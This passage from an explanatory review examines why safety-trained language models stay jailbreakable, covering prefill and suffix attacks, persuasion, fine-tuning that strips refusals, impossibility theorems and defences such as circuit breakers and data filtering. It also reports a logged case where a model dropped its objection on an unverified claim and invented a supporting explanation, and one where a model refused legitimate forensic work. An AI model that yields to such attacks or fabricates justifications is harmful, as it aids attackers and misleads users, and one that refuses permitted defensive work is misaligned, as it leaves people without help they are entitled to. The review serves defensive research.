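Dₖ = Σᵥ p_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) · log [ p_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ],

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. This is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, it was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

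Suppose, as a simplified example, that a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.9 and finishes an answer it has started with probability 0.9, so it gives the full answer with probability 0.81. If safety training cuts the first number to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the full answer falls to 0.0009. The model will pass almost any test that uses plain requests, but an attacker who can supply the opening will still get the rest of the answer nine times out of ten.

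Qi and colleagues trace the shortcut to the usual training examples. People who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

### One weakness behind several attacks

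With an open-weight model, the user can write the first words of the answer and let the model continue. Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from near zero to 42.1%, and supplying 40 raised it to 57.0%. GCG instead searches for prompt suffixes that make the model write an agreeable opening itself. Changing how randomly the model picks its tokens can also produce a harmful opening by chance.

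Shallow training also helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so easily, including fine-tuning on the harmless styled answers that Zhao and colleagues tested. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests and answers. After six parameter updates, the model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions had changed most at the first few tokens.

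They tested this explanation by strongly penalising changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning. In a longer run on the same harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers reached 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned on a harmless summarisation task instead, the penalty cut the rate from 23.4% to 3.2% and barely affected the quality of the summaries. A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose such a penalty, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out.

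Qi and colleagues also tried to make the safety training itself deeper. They took 256 harmful requests with harmful answers, cut the answers off at random points within the first 100 tokens, and trained the model to refuse from there. Half the time they used no harmful opening, and they mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Attack and set of requests | Original model | After deeper training |
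|---|---|---|
| Forced opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied randomness, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied randomness, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's score in a standard comparison of answers to ordinary requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. So a small amount of unusual training data can greatly reduce some vulnerabilities.

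Suffixes remained much more effective than forced openings. This suggests that suffixes do more than make the model start its reply agreeably, which Ben-Tov and colleagues also found on Gemma 2. The model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data after deeper training.

### How later research changed the picture

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that deeper training mostly moves the point of failure to later in the answer. When forced to continue a harmful answer after 500 tokens, an ordinary version of Gemma 2 refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four sets of requests, while a version with the deeper training refused 47–61% of the time. The improvement is large, but the model is still far from reliable, perhaps because the training used much shorter openings. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of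 the time after 100 tokens.

The deeper training gave Gemma 2 almost no protection from automatically written prompts in readable English. One such attack succeeded on 94% of requests, compared with 92% against the ordinary model. Fine-tuning also easily weakened the protection against harmful openings, as just 50 steps on ordinary instructions cut the refusal rate after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%. On Llama 2, deeper training reduced attack success but made the model refuse more harmless requests, an effect that Qi and colleagues' comparison of ordinary answers had not revealed.

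Zhang and colleagues also found that models can still distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones while writing them. They inserted the template tokens that mark the start of an answer partway through an answer, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at those tokens. The classifier separated the two kinds of answer with over 99.5% accuracy. The information needed for a refusal is therefore present, but it often has little effect once the answer is under way.

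Forced openings remain a problem in newer open-weight models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 kinds of opening on 50 models, using 179 clearly harmful requests. Every model was vulnerable, and larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones. Success approached 100% on nearly all models when a request counted as answered if any opening worked, and was 75% on Qwen3-Next Thinking, one of the more resistant models. This count allowed up to 115 attempts per request, so it measures what a persistent attacker could achieve. A provider that hosts its own model can stop users from writing the start of an answer, but open-weight models lack this protection.

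Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found little sign that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, catch what shallow training misses. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A simple classifier predicted whether the model would refuse from its internal activity at the first reasoning token, with 76–88% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Some early predictability is expected because many requests are easy to judge, but once the first fifth of the reasoning was fixed, the rest rarely changed the outcome. Turning reasoning on changed the usual decision for 3–30% of prompts, and no model got better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Much larger commercial models may behave differently.

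### Ordinary persuasion

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested whether techniques that influence people also make language models less likely to refuse. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on, how to make six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion, such as authority or shared identity, they wrote one prompt that used it and a similar one that didn't. They ran every combination 500 times, for 126,000 conversations in all. Another language model rated the answers, and its ratings agreed well with those of two people.

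Persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for every persuasion principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Appeals to shared identity raised compliance from 23% to 45%, while flattery raised it only from 19% to 26%. The largest increase, from 47% to 83%, came from getting the model to answer an easier, related question first.

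The researchers chose substances that models neither always refused nor always helped with, so these rates don't apply to requests that models firmly refuse. The results are also narrower than the huge number of conversations suggests. Repeating a prompt 500 times gives a precise result for that wording, but the study tested only one pair of prompts for each principle. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles.

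They tentatively suggest that models learn social patterns from human writing, in which people defer to experts and return favours, and that training on human preferences reinforces models' tendency to be agreeable. The experiment didn't vary the training, so it can't test this. The effect of the easier question may not need a social explanation, because the conversation already contained a compliant answer and language models tend to continue in the same way. Comparing base models with versions that had different safety training would help separate these causes.

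In an earlier pilot, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from about 33% to 72%. The smaller effect in 2026 may mean that models resist persuasion better, but the pilot also used easier requests, including one to insult the user.

### What real attackers typed

Logs from real attackers suggest that many don't need even this much skill. In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of prompt logs from people using AI for hacking and fraud. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs on machines running coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, attackers only had to claim they had permission, saying that they owned the equipment or were taking part in a security competition. Others divided a harmful project into tasks that looked innocent separately.

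In one case, a man running a bulk-mail operation asked an AI model whether his campaign was legal. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the emails close to phishing. He then claimed that the recipients were former users of his site. The model accepted this without evidence, withdrew its objection and invented an explanation for file names that contradicted his claim.

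The safeguards sometimes worked. Models asked for written authorisation before testing a company's systems, and one refused to build a form for stealing passwords. But one attacker who met resistance switched to a model without safeguards, and another already had a working attack tool by the time the model objected.

The analysis gives no overall success rate, and logs from careless attackers may not represent attackers in general. Some of the users may have been legitimate security researchers. The analysis is still valuable evidence because it records what people typed for their own purposes, rather than prompts that researchers designed to jailbreak a model.

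These cases look like competing objectives in practice. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios, for *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), that models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support professional security testers. Refusing more often can also hinder defenders. A Talos newsletter reports that in July 2026 a cloud model refused to analyse forensic data during a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which delayed the company's response.

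But the two failures don't fully explain why a false claim of permission works, because an honest tester and a thief can send exactly the same words. If the policy is to help authorised testers, a model that sees only the text can't apply it reliably, however well its developer has trained it. Training also can't make a model reliably recognise a harmful project spread across separate sessions if it sees only one of them.

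### General training or repairable safety training?

Shallowness looks like the easiest of these weaknesses to repair. Changing the order of training examples can help, as can the 256 examples that Qi and colleagues used. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), reordering roughly tripled the suppression of harmful text across an answer, including well past the opening. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that some poorly aligned reasoning models recognise harmful requests but, just before answering, lose the tendency to refuse them. Training on the examples where this drop was largest achieved similar safety improvements with 1.7% of the usual data. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still intervenes early, but trains the model to assess the request and make an explicit decision before it answers.

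Theoretical arguments also suggest that shallowness comes from language-model training in general. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that once a refusal has begun, its later words are easy to predict, so they produce only a weak learning signal and training mainly changes the opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise argues that imitation, reinforcement learning and preference optimisation all concentrate learning on early tokens.

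The theory explains why safety training is shallow by default, but it doesn't imply that the training has to be shallow. It assumes that the later words of an answer are predictable, but a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer is not. Training on such refusals should therefore produce a strong learning signal late in the answer, which probably explains why so few examples had such a large effect.

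Mismatched generalisation is hard to repair completely. A developer can add safety examples for a known gap, such as requests in a particular code, but general training keeps producing abilities that nobody has thought to cover. Competing objectives are harder still to repair, because an assistant that follows instructions and respects context will always have some tendency to comply with a well-framed request. Better training can weaken that tendency, as the differences between models show.

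On this evidence, ordinary training gives models harmful abilities and a tendency to comply, and the way developers have done safety training makes both much easier to exploit than they need to be. Developers can fix much of that, but they can't train a model to know whether a stranger who claims permission is telling the truth, because that requires information from outside the conversation.

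## Can it be proved that jailbreaks cannot be trained away?

Several theorems give conditions under which no amount of safety training removes every jailbreak. In the best known, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without eliminating it, some prompt can bring it back. The proof covers only models that meet its assumptions, and real models may not.

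### Two writers in one model

Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the bad source's share before any prompt. It is as if someone had picked one of two writers at random to produce a whole document. The opening sentences are evidence about which writer it was. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad writer after a prompt s are

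[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

Wolf and colleagues also assume that the writers remain distinguishable. However long the text already is, each further sentence by the bad writer raises the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) by more than β on average. Some prompt of n sentences must do at least as well as the average, and for that prompt the log odds are at least

ln[α / (1 − α)] + βn.

The odds are even when this equals zero, so an attacker needs at most about

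n = ln[(1 − α) / α] / β

sentences to give the bad writer half the weight.

Suppose β = 1, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If α = 0.001, the formula gives ln 999, or 6.9, so seven sentences are enough. If α is one in a million, it gives 13.8, so the attacker needs fourteen. Making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer only doubles the length of the prompt needed. The table shows the bad writer's share as the prompt grows.

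| Sentences in the prompt | Starting share 0.001 | Starting share one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 96% | 2% |
| 14 | 99.9% | 55% |
| 17 | over 99.9% | 96% |

The full theorem covers an almost complete takeover. It scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assumes that the bad writer's average score is at most some negative number γ after any prompt. Some prompt of

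[ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / β

sentences then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any positive ε.

Common precautions make the attack longer but don't prevent it. Under some further assumptions, a protective system prompt increases the required length roughly in proportion to how long the system prompt is. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good writer, so the attacker has to write more in total. Having the model write k answers and showing only the best one adds ln(k)/β sentences to the required length, or about seven when k = 1,000 and β = 1.

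### Is a trained model such a mixture?

The theorem assumes that one part of the model's probability distribution has a fixed share and keeps behaving badly whatever came before. This is a demanding assumption, even though any distribution can be split into two parts. For example, the theorem doesn't apply to a model that writes a bad sentence 1% of the time regardless of context. Its bad behaviour never disappears, but no prompt can make it more common. No consistently bad part has a fixed share of this model's distribution, because the chance of two bad sentences in a row is 0.01%, the chance of three is 0.0001%, and so on towards zero.

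Real models respond to context, but training can weaken the link between a bad prompt and a bad answer. If a model has learned from many conversations in which the user is abusive and the assistant stays polite, abusive messages are normal for the good writer too, so they do little to shift the odds.

The shift per sentence may also shrink as the prompt grows. Wolf and colleagues show that the result still holds if the shift shrinks slowly, though the attack gets longer. If β is inversely proportional to the square root of the prompt's length, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer roughly quadruples the length instead of doubling it. The argument fails if the shift shrinks quickly. For example, if it started at 1 and halved with every sentence, the total could never exceed 2, and a starting share of 0.1% would never rise above about 0.7%.

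Wolf and colleagues tested their account on Llama-2-13B-Chat. Nobody can extract the bad writer from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to express a trait, such as disagreeableness, and used its text as the prompt. The chat model took on the trait after about three sentences, and a default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. But when they formatted the copy's text differently, the chat model stayed well behaved. If the chat model contained the copy as a fixed share, its predictions should also have converged on the copy's as the text got longer, but they remained far apart. The assumption therefore seems to hold roughly for some prompts and fail for others. These traits are also very different from a willingness to help with a weapon.

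In the same experiments, β appeared to be about five times higher in the chat model than in its base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. In the worked example, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million while raising β from 1 to 5 would shorten the prompt from seven sentences to three. The evidence for this conjecture covers only two traits and relies on imperfect substitutes for the bad writer.

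Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues tested the mixture idea differently in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024). They gave models prompts containing more and more examples of a behaviour, and fitted a formula based on Bayes' rule to the probability that the model would continue it. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning had lowered the initial weight of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back, as the two-writer account predicts.

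However, formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted the results about equally well, so Arora and colleagues don't claim to prove that language models work this way. In small models trained on artificial text, light fine-tuning mainly changed the weights of different behaviours, while preference optimisation also changed what the models had learned about each one. With more preference optimisation, all the formulas fitted less well. Heavier safety training might therefore do more than adjust α.

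### Can the bad share reach zero?

A language model's final step gives every token a positive probability, so no text is impossible unless the software discards unlikely tokens. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, describe most safety training as reweighting, which makes harmful outputs less likely without making them impossible. They added simple filters to a range of models and found that the rate of harmful outputs fell as they increased the amount of filtering, then levelled off above zero.

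The experiment is weak evidence of a permanent limit. Dutt and colleagues used keywords to decide which outputs were harmful, so some of the remaining outputs may be harmless text that contains those keywords. A better filter might also have left fewer harmful outputs. Wolf and colleagues' theorem requires more than a small positive probability of harmful text, as the model with a constant 1% error rate shows. Their argument would fail if training stopped prompts from making harmful text much more likely, even if such text remained possible.

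### Can an attacker find the prompt?

The proof builds its prompt from sentences by the bad writer, whom a real attacker can't consult directly. The fine-tuned copy shows that a substitute sometimes works. Wolf and colleagues also prove that, if the log ratio doesn't vary too much between texts, most sufficiently long samples from the bad writer would succeed, so the attacker wouldn't need to find one rare string but would still need access to the bad writer.

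They suggest that limiting prompt length might protect a well-aligned model. But the theorem only gives a length at which some attack must work, and shorter attacks may work too. The suffixes that Zou and colleagues found are much shorter than many ordinary requests, and a limit of two or three sentences would make a chatbot nearly useless. Limiting each message separately doesn't solve the problem either, because in the theorem for conversations the attacker can spread the text over several turns.

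A provider could instead watch for long or unusual prompts. The theorem applies only to the model itself, so it doesn't show that a monitored system must fail. However, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses cryptography to argue that filtering can also be computationally intractable.

### Later theorems

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without the two writers. They divide a prompt into a harmful concept and a query, the wording around it. A query counts as a jailbreak if it raises the total probability of harmful answers to a threshold p. They assume that safety training leaves harmful answers possible and that an attacker can change the answer probabilities by up to a distance ε. The chance that a jailbreak exists is then at least

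1 − γₛ[1 − Φ(a)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number a increases with the attacker's power and with the number of harmful answers relative to safe ones. The factor γₛ measures how heavily training concentrates models in the region from which the attacker can't reach a harmful result.

Su and colleagues prove something weaker than the name of their theorem, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", suggests. If training concentrates models heavily enough in the safe region, γₛ becomes large, the bound falls below zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. They also assume that the attacker can move the probabilities, an ability that safety training is partly meant to reduce.

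Su and colleagues used the theory to make a useful change to training. The usual penalty keeps the new model close to the starting model. For harmful requests, they instead compared the new model with the starting model's response to a prompt that also asked it to be safe. Averaged over plain requests and ten kinds of attack, the attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of harmful requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. The score on a general test of helpfulness fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6. The remaining jailbreaks are consistent with the theorem, but results from one modest change to training can't show that better methods would also fail.

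Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, look for small changes to a harmful request's embeddings that make the model more likely to answer without changing how harmful the request seems to it. Let g be the direction that most increases the tendency to answer, and U the set of directions that affect the perceived harm. The part of g outside U is

R = g − proj_U(g),

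which they call a refusal-escape direction. If R is zero, small changes can affect refusal only by changing the perceived harm.

Chen and colleagues prove that removing R completely can conflict with being helpful. They assume that the relevant calculations are analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values in one small region determine their values throughout a connected area. If the same parts of a network must follow one such function exactly near harmful requests, to eliminate R, and a different one near harmless requests, to answer well, no setting of the parameters can do both. But they don't prove that every real model faces this conflict, and they acknowledge that making R small may be enough. An analytic function can come very close to two different targets in two separate regions, so the theorem has little bearing on nearly perfect defences.

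They examined successful jailbreaks from five kinds of attack on five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The escape direction accounted for most of the local shift from refusing to answering. However, they defined the direction of answering separately for each jailbreak, using that jailbreak's own effect on the model, and didn't compare successful attacks with failed ones. The result fits their account but doesn't show that removing the direction would stop the attacks.

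Some theoretical results also suggest that training can help. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) analyses a simplified attention model and finds that training against short attacks can protect against much longer ones. Training on attacks of length about √M is enough to keep the same order of guarantee against attacks of length M. With favourable constants, training on attacks of length 10 could prepare the model for attacks of length 100. The guarantee limits the damage from jailbreaks but doesn't eliminate them, and it shows that a developer can gain protection without training on every attack.

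### Existence, cost and harm

The theorems mostly show that a jailbreak exists, and only for models that meet their conditions. Nobody has proved that every possible safety-trained model meets them. It is still plausible that jailbreaks cannot be trained away in general, because current models keep harmful abilities and respond strongly to context, the two conditions in Wolf and colleagues' argument.

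Proving that a jailbreak exists does not establish how much effort it takes to find one. Even a short prompt can be hard to find among all the possible strings. A prompt can also meet Su and colleagues' definition and still be of little use. If p is one in a million, an attacker who has the right prompt needs a million attempts on average to get one harmful answer. Training that multiplies the number of attempts by a thousand could stop most attackers, and the existence theorem would still hold. The effort required has to be measured on real systems.

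None of these theorems shows that a jailbreak causes harm. Wolf and colleagues score only the next sentence, so an answer can count as bad in their theory even if it is wrong or useless. This is little reassurance about the strongest models, because *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that they remain capable after a jailbreak. Even an accurate answer does harm only if someone can act on it, and it contributes less if that person could easily have found the information elsewhere.

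## How much can the provider fix by training?

Training is the only mitigation that changes the model itself. Refusals learned in training are stored in the model's parameters, so every company that builds on the model gets them without having to switch them on. These refusals can also draw on everything the model understands, including codes that a simpler filter can't read. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) adds that building safety into the parameters makes a product less dependent on checks added afterwards.

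Anyone who downloads a model can remove the protection by retraining it. The protection also depends on how good the original training was, and researchers have tried several ways to improve on ordinary refusal training besides the deeper version that Qi and colleagues developed.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training starts from a set of attacks, A. If x is a harmful request, y a refusal and L the model's loss (low when the refusal is likely), the aim is to find parameters θ that achieve

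min over θ of Σₓ max over a in A of L(θ; a(x), y).

The inner step searches for the most damaging attack on the current model, and the outer step adjusts the model to resist it. The formula does not protect against attacks outside A.

R2D2, a method from 2024, uses GCG suffixes as A and keeps generating new ones during training. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) compares a Mistral model trained this way with an ordinary Mistral chat model. GCG suffixes succeeded 7.8% of the time on the R2D2 model and 88.7% on the ordinary one. But prompts written by another language model succeeded 60–69% of the time on the R2D2 model, compared with 70–86% on the ordinary one. The R2D2 model also scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model handles ordinary requests (6.00 out of 10, compared with 7.60). The two models differed in other parts of their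 training, so the comparison is loose, but the protection clearly didn't extend far beyond suffixes.

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (*CHASE*, 2026) tried to widen the range of attacks. They trained one model to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama 3.1 8B would answer them, without giving it any known jailbreaks to copy. They then trained Llama 3.1 on about 800 each of plain harmful requests and successful rewrites. After reinforcement learning, Llama refused 48% of the rewrites. To make its refusals more consistent, they collected the best ones and trained it to imitate them, mixing in helpful answers to harmless requests.

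They scored answers with a measure called StrongREJECT,

(1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the answer is. A refusal therefore scores 0, and so does a vague, unconvincing answer. Averaged over five kinds of attack that the training hadn't used, the score fell by 43.2%. An otherwise identical model trained on a single family of attacks did not generalise in this way, which is good evidence that variety in the training attacks matters.

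The improvement was uneven, though. The score fell by only 20–28% against an attack that revises its prompt after each refusal. It got worse on one set of requests translated into less common languages, rising from 0.040 to 0.115, which is still low. A standard collection of handwritten role-play prompts succeeded 27.8% of the time.

### Perturbing internal activity

Finding real attack prompts is slow, and a developer can only ever find a small sample of them. Latent adversarial training avoids the search for text by attacking the model's internal activity directly. Let f be the early layers of the model, which turn a request x into internal activity, and g the later layers, which turn that activity into an answer. For each request, the method looks for a small disturbance δ that makes a harmful answer ỹ as likely as possible:

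min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with the size of δ at most ε.

Training then adjusts the model so that it refuses despite the disturbance. The search for a disturbance can follow the gradient continuously instead of swapping tokens, as with embedding suffixes. The hope is that many different jailbreaks cause similar disturbances, so that the same training prepares the model for all of them.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, disturbed four layers at once, as well as the input embeddings. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B.

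| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompts refined by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Forced opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt suffix | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Further refusal training by itself accounts for most of the improvement against suffixes. The disturbances helped most against prompts refined by another model, where refusal training alone had not helped. The method reduced the model's usefulness only slightly. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. On Llama 2, the method used about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, while R2D2 used more than 6,500 times as much.

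Sheshadri and colleagues still found working jailbreaks by hand. Their automated tests used six attacks that were already public, each run with only a fixed amount of effort.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues took a different approach with circuit breakers, which are meant to stop a harmful answer even after an attack has overcome the refusal. The training uses one set of harmful texts and one of ordinary texts. If h is the original model's internal state for a text and h′ the new model's state for the same text, the training minimises

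c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c₂ · ‖h − h′‖.

On harmful texts, the first term pushes the new state until it is at right angles to the old one, so that later layers can no longer use it to continue the answer. The second term keeps the states for ordinary texts where they were. A model that starts a harmful answer should then break off or produce nonsense. The developer needs examples of harmful outputs, but doesn't have to foresee the attacks that might lead to them.

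In ten tests, nine of them with an attack, the average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3. The success rate of forced openings, which exploit shallow safety training, fell from 95.0% to 4.9% on Mistral. MT-Bench scores hardly changed. Training on broad categories of harmful text gave wider protection than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

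These results have not held up well. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) showed that the original tests had overestimated resistance to attacks on the input embeddings, which matter mainly for open-weight models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used circuit breakers to suppress knowledge about biological threats and found that fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the effect. Adding latent adversarial training gave somewhat more resistance to certain prompts but didn't prevent this. Both methods seem to hide an ability more thoroughly than ordinary refusal training does, but leave it recoverable.

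### Reasoning about a written policy

Ordinary refusal training gives a model examples of requests to refuse, but usually not the rules behind those decisions. In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches the rules themselves. A model with the written policy in its prompt reasons about each request before answering, and a judge model that also has the policy selects the best examples. The developer then trains the model on those examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the relevant rules. Afterward, reinforcement learning rewards answers that follow the policy.

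A rule can cover cases that the training examples missed. If a request is in an unusual code, for instance, the model can decode it while reasoning and then apply the rule to its meaning. Policy reasoning therefore directly addresses mismatched generalisation. OpenAI reported that its reasoning models became more resistant to jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless requests.

Ri and colleagues' tests of four open-weight models showed that reasoning alone doesn't guarantee this benefit, but the tests didn't isolate the effect of learning a policy. A developer could isolate it by training two copies of one model on the same requests, one with the policy and one without, and attacking both with equal effort. Even a well-learned policy doesn't solve the problem of false claims about permission.

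### Why fixed tests mislead

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences, including circuit breakers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Most of the 12 were research methods, tested one at a time, and several were designed against prompt injection. We therefore can't infer from these results how often a commercial model with several safeguards would fail, but they show how unreliable the usual tests are.

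A fixed test measures how well a model resists attacks chosen in advance. Public collections of jailbreaks are small, and developers often train on these collections or similar ones, so a model can do well by learning what those prompts look like. In most of machine learning, a model overfitted in this way is still useful on typical cases, but an attacker deliberately looks for atypical ones. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break.

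A fixed test also doesn't measure how well a model withstands repeated attempts. Suppose a model resists 99% of new attack prompts, and each prompt has an independent chance of success. An attacker who tries 300 prompts has a 95% chance that at least one will work. In practice, attempts are not independent because the attacker learns from each failure, which usually makes a successful attack more likely.

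In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi and colleagues tested a retrained model on a standard set of prompts that others had made with GCG and with a prompt-refining attack. None of the prompts worked. When they ran the prompt-refining attack afresh, so that it could respond to the model's refusals, retraining reduced harmfulness scores by only about a quarter.

Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training has produced real robustness in image recognition when the search for attacks takes place inside the training loop, though only against the kinds of attack included in the search. R2D2 fits this pattern well, since it strongly resists GCG but only weakly resists readable prompts.

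### Removing dangerous material from the training data

All of these methods start with a model that already has the harmful ability. A provider can instead try to prevent the model from acquiring that ability, so that a successful jailbreak gives an attacker little harmful help.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To keep the models from learning specialised knowledge relevant to biological weapons, they filtered the training data using a list of terms drawn from 24,453 scientific documents. The simplest version of the filter removed every document that contained enough of these terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In another version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless, which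 reduced the share removed there to 5.0%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The main test was a set of multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original version, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

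The filtered models were also unusually hard to retrain. Most safeguards added after pre-training fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, and the models still performed worse on it than the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge. These results are the strongest evidence that training can protect an open-weight model, because the attacker has to supply the knowledge rather than just remove a refusal.

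Filtering the training data does not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A model connected to a search engine could therefore recover much of what the filter removed. Circuit breakers reduced this ability, and combining them with filtering gave stronger protection than either method alone, but the combination did not resist every attack. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible benefit for closed models in the ability to use supplied information, since a provider could keep sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users.

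Adding false information worked less well than removing true information. The researchers had another model insert errors into biology papers and trained on the altered papers, but this gave no clear extra protection and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect that the false papers still taught the models enough about the subject to guess well.

These models were small and had not learned to act as assistants. The test measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out a project. A much stronger model might work out some missing facts from related ones.

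### When an ability returns through general skill

Hacking is a harder case, because much of the skill is also useful for ordinary programming. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Refusals had given its predecessor, Kimi K3, little protection. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government evaluators found K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with offensive hacking.

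K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in its general data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested whether the model could turn recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks, with three attempts per task.

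| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement from post-training, 9.5 of 57.2 percentage points. The released model still scored almost 48 points higher than K3, even though Moonshot had tried to exclude security material from the added training.

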